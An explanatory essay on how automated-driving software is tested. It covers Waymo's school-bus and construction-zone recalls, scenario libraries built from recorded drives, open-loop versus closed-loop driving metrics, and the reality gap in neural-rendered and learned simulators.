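The recalls are fairly weak evidence of gaps in the data. Every driver is familiar with school buses, floods and roadworks, and Waymo had obviously thought of school buses, since it named them in its rule about priority vehicles. It apparently did not foresee a particular combination of that rule, the new prediction method and a waiting car. In the flood case, even a perfect score for detecting water would not have revealed the problem.

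The recalls are better evidence for the gap between specified and intended behavior. A company can label every school bus correctly and test the detector on as many as it likes, but those tests don't cover when the car should start moving again.

### What fleets and deliberate searches can find

Developers of automated driving can reasonably reply that they don't rely on a single fixed dataset. They run large fleets, watch for unusual events, build corner-case datasets of rare situations, and pay people to look for errors. Each of these can turn unknown scenarios into known ones.

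A larger fleet is more likely to encounter rare situations. Suppose a situation occurs once in every 10 million kilometers of driving. Three recording cars that each drive 200 kilometers a day for four months cover about 72,000 kilometers, so they have about a 0.7% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each driving 40 kilometers a day, encounters it every two and a half days on average, though whether the company finds out depends on the triggers that select which data the cars send back.

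Waymo's first recall shows how quickly a fleet can expose a problem. The company deployed the August software widely in mid-September 2025. Its field monitoring found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigating an increase in such events traced the cause. Waymo began installing the fix on November 5, about seven weeks after wide deployment, and reported no collisions from this behavior. A fixed set of recordings from before August would not have contained these events, because the new software caused them.

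However, this monitoring finds a problem only after it has occurred among other people on the road. Police had by then issued 12 citations connected with the behavior. The cars share the same software, so when one makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it. Seven of them entered the same kind of closed lane in the Bay Area on a single day. Such events are not independent, and a larger fleet increases both the number of observations and the public's exposure to the risk.

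A scenario can also stay hazardous after it becomes known. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

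One of these later incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and rightly asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

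Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo had also met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that recognizing the buses' signals had become a concern too, although it doesn't show that earlier data lacked them.

Something similar happened with construction zones. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by the end of June 2026, but on November 5 three of them drove into another construction zone. A day later, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state pointed out that the new incidents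 came after corrective actions for similar ones in May (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Construction zones vary widely, so fixing how the cars handle some of them does not mean they will handle the next one safely.

A company can deliberately search for errors before an incident by paying people for every image they find on which the detector is confidently wrong. This finds errors that an uncertainty trigger misses, such as the detector reporting an empty gap between the vans. A participant who knows that children stand between parked cars can photograph one there and submit the picture. But the payment must depend on a person's judgment of the right answer. If the company checks submissions against its existing annotation rules, it will reject the picture, because under those rules a mostly hidden child needs no box.

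People also search where they expect to succeed, so a hundred rejected submissions are not evidence that few errors remain. Nor can the company apply the Good-Turing estimate to what they find, because they didn't choose their examples at random. For that estimate, it would need a separate, uniformly sampled part of the collection, like the uniformly sampled quarter of nuImages, and a category list fine enough to distinguish the events that matter.

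## Scenario libraries and recorded drives as test cases

Companies want to test every new version of their software on the dangerous situations they already know about, without waiting for those situations to happen again. They therefore keep a *scenario library*, a collection of traffic situations used as test cases. Many of these come from *logs*, the recorded sensor data and vehicle states of real drives. According to *scenario.center* (2024), a paper on building such a library, city traffic is too open-ended for road tests alone to establish safety.

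### From a log to a test case

Perception software turns the log into an *object list*, which gives the type, position and speed of every road user it found at each moment. A *scenario detector* then searches the list for a pattern, such as a cyclist entering the car's lane from the side. Engineers describe each match with a few parameters, such as the cyclist's speed, and fit a probability distribution to the values. They draw new sets of values from this distribution and turn each set into a test case.

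A scenario detector that works this way can find only what is in the object list. *RefAV* (2025), on finding scenarios from plain-language descriptions, mainly considers methods that first track all objects and then choose among the tracks, so a cyclist who has no track cannot be selected.

A scenario search can miss a car even when the software detected it. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule for finding a car that cuts in from the right. The car must drive in the lane to the right, then be partly in the recording car's lane, and then be fully ahead of the recording car within a set distance. The same tracked car must meet all three conditions. If the tracking software loses the car halfway and gives it a new number, it records one car that disappeared from the right lane and another that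 appeared ahead, and neither satisfies the rule.

In the 850 Argoverse 2 drives that the researchers searched, the software split 34.1% of the annotated tracks into two or more pieces. The method found 18 of 64 cut-ins from video alone. It also found only 31 of 54 school buses, and missed the others mostly because other objects partly hid them. A carmaker would probably do better, since the researchers used a general-purpose detector, not one trained specifically on driving data.

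When Ramdhan and colleagues added positions and speeds from the dataset's annotations, the method found 50 of the 64 cut-ins. But they had compiled the list of 64 by applying the same definition to the same annotations and maps, so part of this improvement is agreement with the data used to make the list. They acknowledge that they were measuring agreement with a rule-based method. They also checked 30 of the listed scenarios by hand, but this could not reveal scenarios missing from the list.

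Engineers also use such searches to look for gaps in a dataset. The method found no cut-ins on snow or ice, which could mean that none happened or that the software missed them. The recordings probably contain very little snow, because the method also found no snow or ice in 1,304 instances of the car following another vehicle. The drives contained no school bus with its stop sign extended, so the researchers added seven dashcam videos from the internet. They knew to look for this situation because of the investigation into Waymo's robotaxis.

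### The cyclists missing from the library

Scenarios missing from the library can make a detector's score too high. Suppose a log contains 1,000 cyclist crossings and the car's detector missed 20 of them, so its recall is 98%. To build the library, the company runs a larger labeling model on the log offline. This model misses 15 cyclists, all of them among the 20 that the detector missed.

The library then holds 985 crossings, and the detector found 980 of them, so the detector's measured recall is 99.5%. The company counts five misses instead of 20 and underestimates the miss rate by a factor of about four.

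The error comes from the overlap between the two models' misses, not from the number of missing crossings.

| Cyclists missed by the labeling model | Of these, also missed by the detector | Detector's hits in the library | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 980 of 985 | 99.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 973 of 985 | 98.8% |
| 15 | 0 | 965 of 985 | 98.0% |

In general, let d be the share of cyclists that the detector misses, m the share that the labeling model misses, and b the share that both miss. Then

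measured recall = (1 − d − m + b) / (1 − m).

If the two models' misses are independent, b equals d × m and the formula reduces to 1 − d, the true recall. If the misses overlap more than this, the measured recall is too high, however long the log is.

Some overlap is likely when both models work from the same recording. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that the most common way to make reference labels is to use the raw data of the sensors under test. Offline software can use earlier and later data to label a cyclist who is briefly hidden behind a van. But if the sensors never had a clear view of him, the labels will probably omit him too. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data* (2022) therefore recommends improving the recording vehicles' perception before relying on the extracted scenarios for statistical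 validation.

### Fitted parameters and replayed objects

Missing crossings also distort the test cases that engineers generate from the library. Suppose the 985 recorded cyclists rode at an average of 4 meters per second, with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers fit a normal distribution to these speeds. Suppose also that the 15 missing cyclists all rode at 8 meters per second, too fast for the labeling model to track. In the fitted distribution, a speed of 8 or more has a probability of about 0.003%, so the company should expect 0.3 such cyclists in 10,000 sampled test cases, compared with 150 at the rate in the log.

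Engineers don't have to sample in proportion to the fitted distribution. Hoss and colleagues describe running more tests where the risk is high. But to cover the fast cyclists, someone would have to extend the range of speeds beyond the library's, using knowledge of cyclists rather than the fitted data.

Public driving data may have a similar gap. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the trajectories in Waymo's dataset with independently recorded ones and found that Waymo's included too few short following distances and too little sharp braking. The two datasets also differ in place, period and sensors, so the study doesn't establish the cause of the discrepancy. It advises researchers to consider whether smoothing has altered the data.

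Extracting scenarios from recorded drives normally involves smoothing the data. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) extracted 215,090 scenarios from the same Waymo dataset after filling in missing data and reducing noise. Filling gaps can repair broken tracks, but noise reduction can flatten a short, hard braking maneuver. A distribution fitted to the smoothed data would then produce test cases in which other cars brake more gently than they do in traffic.

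The finished test cases usually test the *planner*, the software that decides how the car should move. Hoss and colleagues found that scenario-based testing had concentrated on planning and control, and that OpenSCENARIO, a common file format for scenarios, was designed for such tests. In these tests, the planner receives the cyclist's exact position, as if perception were perfect, so it may brake correctly in all 985 crossings, including the five in which the car's detector missed the cyclist.

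Engineers can make the test more realistic by deleting objects from the list, a technique called *fault injection*, but they need to know how often the detector misses cyclists. If they take that rate from the library, they will delete 0.5% of the cyclists instead of 2%. They can also test perception by running each new detector on the stored camera images, but they would still score it against the library's 985 crossings.

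### Scoring a model against the human driver's path

Researchers also use recorded drives to test *end-to-end* driving models, which go from sensor data to a planned path. In *open-loop testing*, the model plans a path at each moment of the recording, but the recorded car follows the human driver's route regardless. The usual score on nuScenes is the *path error*, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's positions over the next three seconds. The human driver's path therefore serves as the specification. If the driver overtook a cyclist and the model plans to wait behind the cyclist, the model gets a large error for a safe plan.

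The score also rewards a model for extending the car's current motion. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a simple network without camera or lidar input whose average path error was about 20% lower than that of models that used sensors. But its inputs included the human driver's previous path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed that input and gave a similar network only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, which also received data on the car's motion.

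| Planning method | Average path error | Planned paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.7% |

The network without cameras had the lowest path error. Blank images reduced VAD's object-detection score to zero but increased its path error by only 9 centimeters. When Li and colleagues left the images intact and halved the speed reported to VAD, its path error rose to 3.19 meters.

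One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead. Another is that the car's motion already reflects what the human driver saw. If she has begun to brake for a child, a model without cameras can predict from the recorded deceleration that she will keep slowing down. When the model drives the car itself, no human is there to start braking.

Averaging hides rare dangers in path errors, as it does in detection errors. Suppose the driver begins to brake at 2 meters per second squared and the model plans to continue at constant speed. Its planned position is wrong by 1 meter after one second, 4 meters after two and 9 meters after three, for an average of about 4.7 meters. If this happens in one scene in a hundred, it adds less than 5 centimeters to the model's average path error, which is less than half the difference between UniAD and the network without cameras.

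Li and colleagues also measured how often a planned path hits the road edge, and this ranks the networks differently than the path error does. UniAD and VAD, which use cameras, both hit the edge less often than the network without them. So the recordings contain evidence that cameras help, but the path error shows little of it.

### Does a good open-loop score predict good driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results from closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions change what it encounters next. The closed-loop *driving score* combines the share of a route the model completes with penalties for collisions, running red lights and driving too slowly.

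Wang and colleagues compared path error with driving score for seven models. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 meters, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 meters. If path error predicted driving score well, their rank correlation would be close to −1, because lower errors would go with higher scores. The paper reports −0.36, which is not statistically significant, though the values it lists give about −0.14. With only seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore found no reliable connection, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

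A safety-based score did much better. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a planned path of four seconds and calculates

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

A plan that leaves the road scores zero on NAVSIM, however closely it follows the human driver's path. Across eight models, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score in simulation. The two scores disagreed on the order of three of the 28 pairs of models. Two of these pairs involved SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulation. SafeDrive was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly.

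Eight models are a small sample, and they differ in sensors, network design and training data. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. The models in the three reversed pairs were only six to nine points apart, so chance may have contributed to the reversals. The correlation is between benchmark scores and simulator scores, so it doesn't show how well either predicts driving on real roads.

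The safety-based score is still tied to the recorded drive. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so they don't brake or swerve when the model cuts them off. An extended version of the score also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule. This is sensible when everyone has to cross a lane line to pass a parked van, but it also excuses a model for running a red light that the human driver ran.

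Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaWanle* that NAVSIM tests only situations that the human driver reached. Four models succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM but completed between 9% and 68% in closed-loop simulation, even under a more lenient rule. A small error at the start of a turn could cause a failure. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, one model failed 14 of 44 turns that it had otherwise completed. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car entering a junction at the wrong angle.

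### Scenarios from crash records, law and experts

Developers can write scenarios from crash records, traffic law or an expert's analysis of what might go wrong, instead of drawing them from the company's logs. Such a scenario can include its own standard of correctness, for example that the car must stop for a child who steps out between parked vans. This requirement doesn't depend on the annotators' rulebook or the detector that processed the logs.

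These scenarios can expose failures that don't show up in scores on recorded drives. Gao and colleagues cite a study of collision scenarios modeled on those of Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars. Faced with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%. On the recorded drives in nuScenes, fewer than 0.4% of either model's planned paths hit another road user or obstacle. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the collision scenarios are much harder than everyday driving, but the results on recorded drives gave little indication of this weakness.

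Regulators can also take the choice of tests away from the manufacturer. According to Hoss and colleagues, the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on highways calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the car's field of view. An outside testing body selects the exact values, such as where the pedestrian stands, so they do not depend on the manufacturer's recordings.

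Written scenarios depend on the knowledge and judgment of the people who write them. Crash records leave out near misses and describe mostly human errors, so they are a poor guide to mistakes that only automated cars make. Hoss and colleagues describe a database that accepts accident data but assigns each event to a predefined scenario type, so an unusual crash can't be entered correctly until someone has thought of a suitable type.

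Traffic law requires interpretation. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a marked crossing in Germany while a pedestrian wants to cross just beside it. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult will wait, but a child may believe she has the right of way and walk into the road. Passengers may want the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early. If the developers assume that everyone waits, their test scenarios will probably contain the same assumption. Salem and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with the rule it interprets, so that others can find and challenge it.

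Experts can miss things even when software helps them combine what they know. Suppose they enter six types of road user, five types of weather and four lighting conditions into a program that generates every combination. It will produce 120 scenarios, including some the experts would not have thought of. But none will include an electric scooter unless someone entered it as a type of road user.

To test a detector, engineers also need sensor data for each written scenario. They can search existing logs, but a label search will miss the child between the vans if the annotators drew no box around her. They can stage the scene on a test track without relying on the logs, but each scenario takes a lot of work and may look unrealistic, especially in artificial rain. Simulation takes much less effort, but Hoss and colleagues warn that it is hard to reproduce how sensors interact with their real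 surroundings.

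## Simulators built from the same recordings

The carmaker can test its detector on simulated camera images of a child stepping out between parked vans. The simulator also allows closed-loop testing. But its images contain only what people built into it or what a program learned from recordings, so they may differ from what a real camera would capture.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart. A simulator that is easier than the road hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator with flaws can cause false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults the car doesn't have. False alarms are less dangerous because engineers investigate reported failures and can discover that the simulator caused them, whereas they have little reason to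 investigate a test the car passed.

How much a simulator depends on the company's recordings varies with how it is made.

| Simulator | What it takes from recordings | What it can add | What it cannot reliably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand in a game engine | Little, mostly measurements for calibration | Any object or movement that someone has modeled | Anything nobody modeled, and the full irregularity of real surfaces and light |
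| Reconstructed from a log | The layout and appearance of one recorded scene | Views from nearby positions, and changed traffic | Surfaces the cameras never saw, and effects the renderer can't reproduce |
| World model | Patterns in how scenes look and change | Entirely new scenes and events | Events that its training videos rarely or never contained |

### Streets built by hand

In a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, designers make three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people, and software calculates what a camera would see. Such a simulator can show dangerous events that a fleet rarely records. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) used game engines to produce collisions, cars leaving the road and aggressive maneuvers. In CARLA, the team disturbed the movements of the test car or a nearby vehicle. They found the physics consistent, but the simulators covered only certain traffic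 scenarios.

The engine also has the exact position of every object. If a designer places a child between two vans, the engine can label her even when only her head shows, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator noticing her. But the team still has to decide whether the detector should report her. If the team applies the old annotation rule to keep the simulated labels comparable with the real ones, that rule removes her box, and the simulated test, like the recorded one, doesn't check whether the detector finds her.

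Appearance is a separate difficulty. A simulator's pedestrian figures might all have clean outlines, which would make them easier to detect than people in winter coats, or they might look so artificial that the detector misses them. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which failures found in simulation recurred only partly on the physical platform.

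### Reconstructed drives

Neural rendering avoids most of the manual modeling by learning a scene from a recording. One common form, the *neural radiance field* or NeRF, is a function that returns a color and density for any point in space and any viewing direction. To render a pixel, software follows the line of sight from the camera, evaluates the function at many points along it, and combines the results. Training adjusts the function until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The software can then render the scene from positions where there was no camera.

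A company can rebuild only the drives it has kept, often those that its scenario detector picked out. The simulator also has to model moving cars and people separately from the fixed background, and some methods use labeled boxes to tell them apart. Annotation rules can therefore affect the simulator. If no box marks the child between the vans, these methods treat her as part of the background, and she will probably look blurred if she moves.

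Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how reconstructed images affect perception. They reconstructed scenes from nuScenes with NeuRAD, then the leading method for driving data. They kept some camera images out of the reconstruction and rendered the same views with NeuRAD, which gave them pairs of real and rendered images. They ran three object detectors trained on real images on both versions, and did the same with MapTRv2, the mapping network whose score had fallen sharply once its training and test streets were separate.

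The table gives average precision on both versions. *Agreement* measures how closely a network's detections on one version match its detections on the other. Each set of detections serves in turn as the labels for the other, and the two scores are averaged. A value of 100 means the network made the same detections on both versions, including the same mistakes.

| Network | Real images | Rendered images | Relative drop | Agreement |
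|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2, original split | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, split by place | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.8% | 67.1 |

The detectors lost between a quarter and more than half of their average precision on the rendered images, mainly through missed objects and false detections. PETR and BEVFormer were practically equal on real images, but BEVFormer led by almost nine points on rendered ones. A carmaker that tested only in the simulator would wrongly conclude that BEVFormer was much better.

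The conditions favored the renderer. Each tested view lay between recorded views, and Lindström and colleagues used only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural rendering method for driving data could then handle lens flare or water spray. So the comparison doesn't cover a low sun or a truck's spray, either of which can hide a pedestrian from a camera. NeuRAD also treats every road user as a rigid object, which suits cars better than people, whose arms and legs move as they walk.

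Further training on a mixture of real and rendered images narrowed the gap. FCOS3D's score on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its score on real ones fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.2. This is a legitimate way to make the simulator more useful, as long as the company ships the retrained detector. But it only makes the detector less sensitive to the renderer's flaws, and the test still lacks the missing flare and spray.

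The main reason to reconstruct a drive is to let the car leave its recorded path, but the evidence for that use is much weaker. Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car sideways by up to 2 meters. For a version of BEVFormer that they had trained to tolerate rendered images, average precision fell from 32.3 to 26.9, and agreement with its detections on the real images fell from 77.4 to 59.5. They had adjusted the positions of the labels and detections for the shift but had no real images from the shifted positions, so the detector might have done worse because the images were poorer or because another car now blocked its view.

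In one shifted scene, the road edge should have run beneath the car, but MapTRv2 still drew the car inside the road. Such positions are rare in its training data, so the network might have made this mistake with a perfect image too. When the researchers added rendered views from rotated cameras to the training data, the network's score on views turned by 90 degrees rose from 5.2 to 17.3 on the split by place. This suggests unfamiliar viewpoints caused part of the drop, but it doesn't show how large the remaining error from rendering is.

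### Pairs of real and simulated drives

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later found much closer agreement between real drives and runs in an internal simulator that reconstructs logged scenes by neural rendering. For 138 events at intersections, it compared how close the car came to another vehicle in reality and in simulation. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

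Their aim was to get more information from a limited number of real tests. Suppose the simulator predicts larger distances for the 138 paired events than for several hundred other events of the same kind. The real average of the 138 is then probably too high as well, and engineers can correct it downward. Let n be the number of pairs, k the number of additional simulated events, V the variance of the real measurements between events and ρ the correlation. With the best choice of correction,

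variance of the estimated average = (V / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (n + k)).

With 781 additional simulated events, the correction reduced this variance by 82.9%. Real tests alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision.

This is a strong reply to blanket distrust of simulators, because the method does not require the simulator to be right. The real tests determine the correlation between simulation and reality, and if it is low, the simulated events hardly affect the estimate. In the same paper, 200 paired tests of a four-legged robot had a correlation of 0.07, and the additional simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

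But the value of 0.995 applies to the conditions in which Luo and colleagues collected the pairs. The simulator rebuilt the same logged scenes that supplied the real measurements, and the same driving software controlled both the real and simulated cars. If the software behaves similarly in both, the simulated car stays close to the recorded path, where reconstruction is most accurate. The result therefore doesn't show how well the simulator works for new software that swerves where the old software braked, or for a street that no one recorded.

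Individual events can also have sizable errors despite a high correlation. If the distances are in meters, the published variance implies that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 meters across events. At a correlation of 0.995, even the best straight-line prediction of the real distance from the simulated one would typically be off by about 1.2 meters. That error is small compared with an average distance of about 10 meters, but large if the car passes another vehicle with 1 meter to spare. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates only averages, and that safety also depends on rare, extreme cases. The method also assumes that the real and simulated events are independent draws from the conditions of use, but companies often collect the interesting ones.

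Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the reality gap and recorded separately how each one used reality to build its approach and what it compared the results with. This distinction is useful for judging such evidence, because real footage can make a simulated street look convincing without establishing that a car would behave the same way on the real street. Researchers need a comparison with real behavior to establish that. *Sim2Val* used the same drives to rebuild the scenes and to check the simulated behavior, which is a sound way to measure how faithful a reconstruction is. The company would need real drives from other places to find out whether the simulator also predicts behavior there.

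Of the 235 studies, 94% report some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, report measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones can't show whether the remaining differences would change the result of a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that even measures from several groups don't establish which difference caused which result.

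### A robot that never fell in the recordings

Unlike a reconstruction, a learned simulator predicts the next state from the recent past and the chosen action, then uses that prediction as input for the following step. Errors can therefore build up, much as they do when a driving model leaves the human driver's path.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Developers use such a simulator to train a *policy*, the software that chooses the robot's actions, without a physical robot. The simulator predicts measurements such as body speed, joint angles and joint torques. It has no camera input, so the audit covers motion, not perception.

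The public recording contained 10,000 rows of data, covering 200 seconds of walking with no falls. Singh rebuilt the simulator's network, trained it on part of this recording, and found it accurate on the part he had held out. He then trained walking policies inside three of these rebuilt simulators and tested the policies in a separate physics simulator, which he had built by hand from the manufacturer's description of the robot.

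The learned simulators predicted a fall in at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%). In the physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A policy released by the system's developers fell in only one of 80 episodes there, so it was possible to walk in that simulator.

The held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out recordings contained no falls either. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true movements leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. Training also drove the policies toward these errors, because it rewards whatever seems to work. The resulting imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy.

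Checking predictions over only a short period made the problem worse. In a related comparison, simulators trained to predict a single step had 14% less error over one step than simulators trained to predict eight steps, but more than five times as much error after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds. A developer who compared only the next predicted state with the recording would have chosen the simulators that were far less accurate over the longer period.

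The missing falls do not fully explain the failure. The system's original simulator also failed to predict all eight falls tested for its own policy, yet policies trained in it could walk, though not very reliably. Singh also generated 6 million steps of new data in the physics simulator, including data from policies that fell, but policies trained in simulators built from these data did not walk either. One of these simulators predicted too many falls. In it, the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes, although it almost never fell in the physics simulator. Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in his own training setup.

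The audit covers one robot and one gait on flat ground, and its recordings came from a simulator rather than a physical robot. The audit therefore can't show how often learned simulators for cars have similar faults. But the mechanism isn't specific to legged robots. Developers train a model on recordings without failures and test it on other such recordings, and neither step requires the model to represent failures correctly.

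A driving simulator that generates images might fail to show a collision that would really happen. Suppose the detector overlooks a child and the car keeps going. The simulator must generate images that almost no recording contains, because human drivers usually stop. It might show the child stepping out of the way, as pedestrians in its training videos normally do, and the company would record the drive as safe. Software that is only tested in the simulator is less likely to exploit such errors than software trained in it. However, if engineers repeatedly choose the version with the best simulated result, they may also favor versions that benefit from those errors.

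### Correct outcomes and wrong failures

Developers can check a learned simulator by comparing how often several policies succeed in it and in a reference environment. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulator that does well in this comparison also reproduces how the policies fail. They tested seven world models on robot manipulation tasks, such as picking up objects and sorting blocks. Their main experiment used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, as the reference and ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks.

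DW05, the best model by success rate, had an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference. For the stages at which the policies failed, such as grasping or placing an object, its correlation was only 0.052. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain this, because repeated reference runs had correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for stages.

In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In runs simulated by the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on the simulation would try to improve how the robot places blocks, although the robot failed far more often at grasping. A simulated car could mislead engineers in the same way if it collided about as often as a real one but for a different reason, such as braking late rather than failing to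 detect a pedestrian.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 60 small scene changes that reduced a policy's success in the reference environment. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world models understated how much success changed. For example, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced one policy's success from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a decrease of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an increase. The researchers chose the scene changes for their large effects, which could have made the reference figures too extreme. But they measured these figures again with fresh runs before the comparison, so selection probably explains little of the difference.

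The benchmark shows that agreement on outcomes and agreement on failures need separate tests. It doesn't show that a world model with excellent agreement on outcomes would still get the failures wrong, because success rates matched poorly for most of the seven models. The results also come from robot arms and hands, not cars.

Developers can partly repair this weakness by giving the model examples of failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful robot demonstrations and changed the actions, for instance by having the robot release an object too early. They executed the changed actions to see which failed, then trained existing world models on the results. A model trained further on the usual data predicted success for 80% of 484 such failures in one simulated set of tasks. Adding the executed examples reduced this to 30%, and the average over four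 separately trained models was 38%.

After the repair, the model wrongly classed 38% of successful runs as failures, up from 31%, and on one set of longer tasks it still couldn't distinguish success from failure better than chance. On a physical robot arm, however, the share of failures for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 90% to 33%. Every improvement came from carrying out actions that were not in the original demonstrations. A carmaker can try such actions on a test track with a dummy, but not on a public road with a child.

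### Events that nobody has recorded

In announcing its World Model, Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own road data learn "from limited experience". It therefore built its own simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a very large and varied collection of other people's videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the format its cars' sensors deliver.

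Engineers can describe a scene in words, specify the positions of other road users, or change the car's actions in a recorded drive. Waymo shows simulations of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. It also acknowledges that reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, and presents examples in which its World Model keeps the scene consistent.

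The argument is right that a simulator trained on general video can show situations missing from the fleet's logs, so its scenes no longer depend only on where Waymo's cars have driven. But general video is also a selective sample. People film elephants and tornadoes because they are remarkable, so the videos rarely show something as ordinary as a child's shoulder between two parked vans.

A generated event is also much harder to check than to produce. Engineers can compare generated images and lidar data with recordings when Waymo has driven through the street being simulated. If the simulation includes an elephant, which no Waymo car has met, they can compare the camera images with ordinary videos of elephants, but they have no Waymo lidar recording of such an encounter. The system has to infer the lidar data from what it learned about other objects. Waymo's announcement includes no figures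 comparing its simulations with real drives, for ordinary or rare scenes. Waymo does say that simulations converted from real dashcam videos are the most realistic and factual, because they start from actual footage.

Xiaomi's engineers describe in more detail where their world model's rare events come from. For training, they combined 5.4 million samples of driving, 3.6 million of robotics and 3.6 million of general video with a much smaller collection of collisions and other unusual events:

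| Source of the unusual events | Training samples |
|---|---|
| Game engines | 37,000 |
| Another video generator | 29,000 |
| Public videos and datasets | 12,000 |

These 78,000 samples are about 0.6% of the total, and 85% of them are synthetic, so what the world model learned about crashes partly reflects how game engines and another generator depict them. If both show pedestrians staying clearly visible until impact, the new simulator may do the same.

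The engineers checked the video generator's prompts for physical consistency, including reaction times, braking distances and weather, and removed poor videos by hand. These human checks don't depend on the fleet's recordings. A reviewer can reject a truck that stops impossibly fast or a shadow that falls toward the sun, but nobody can tell by looking whether a slight blur around a half-hidden child makes her easier or harder for a particular detector to find.

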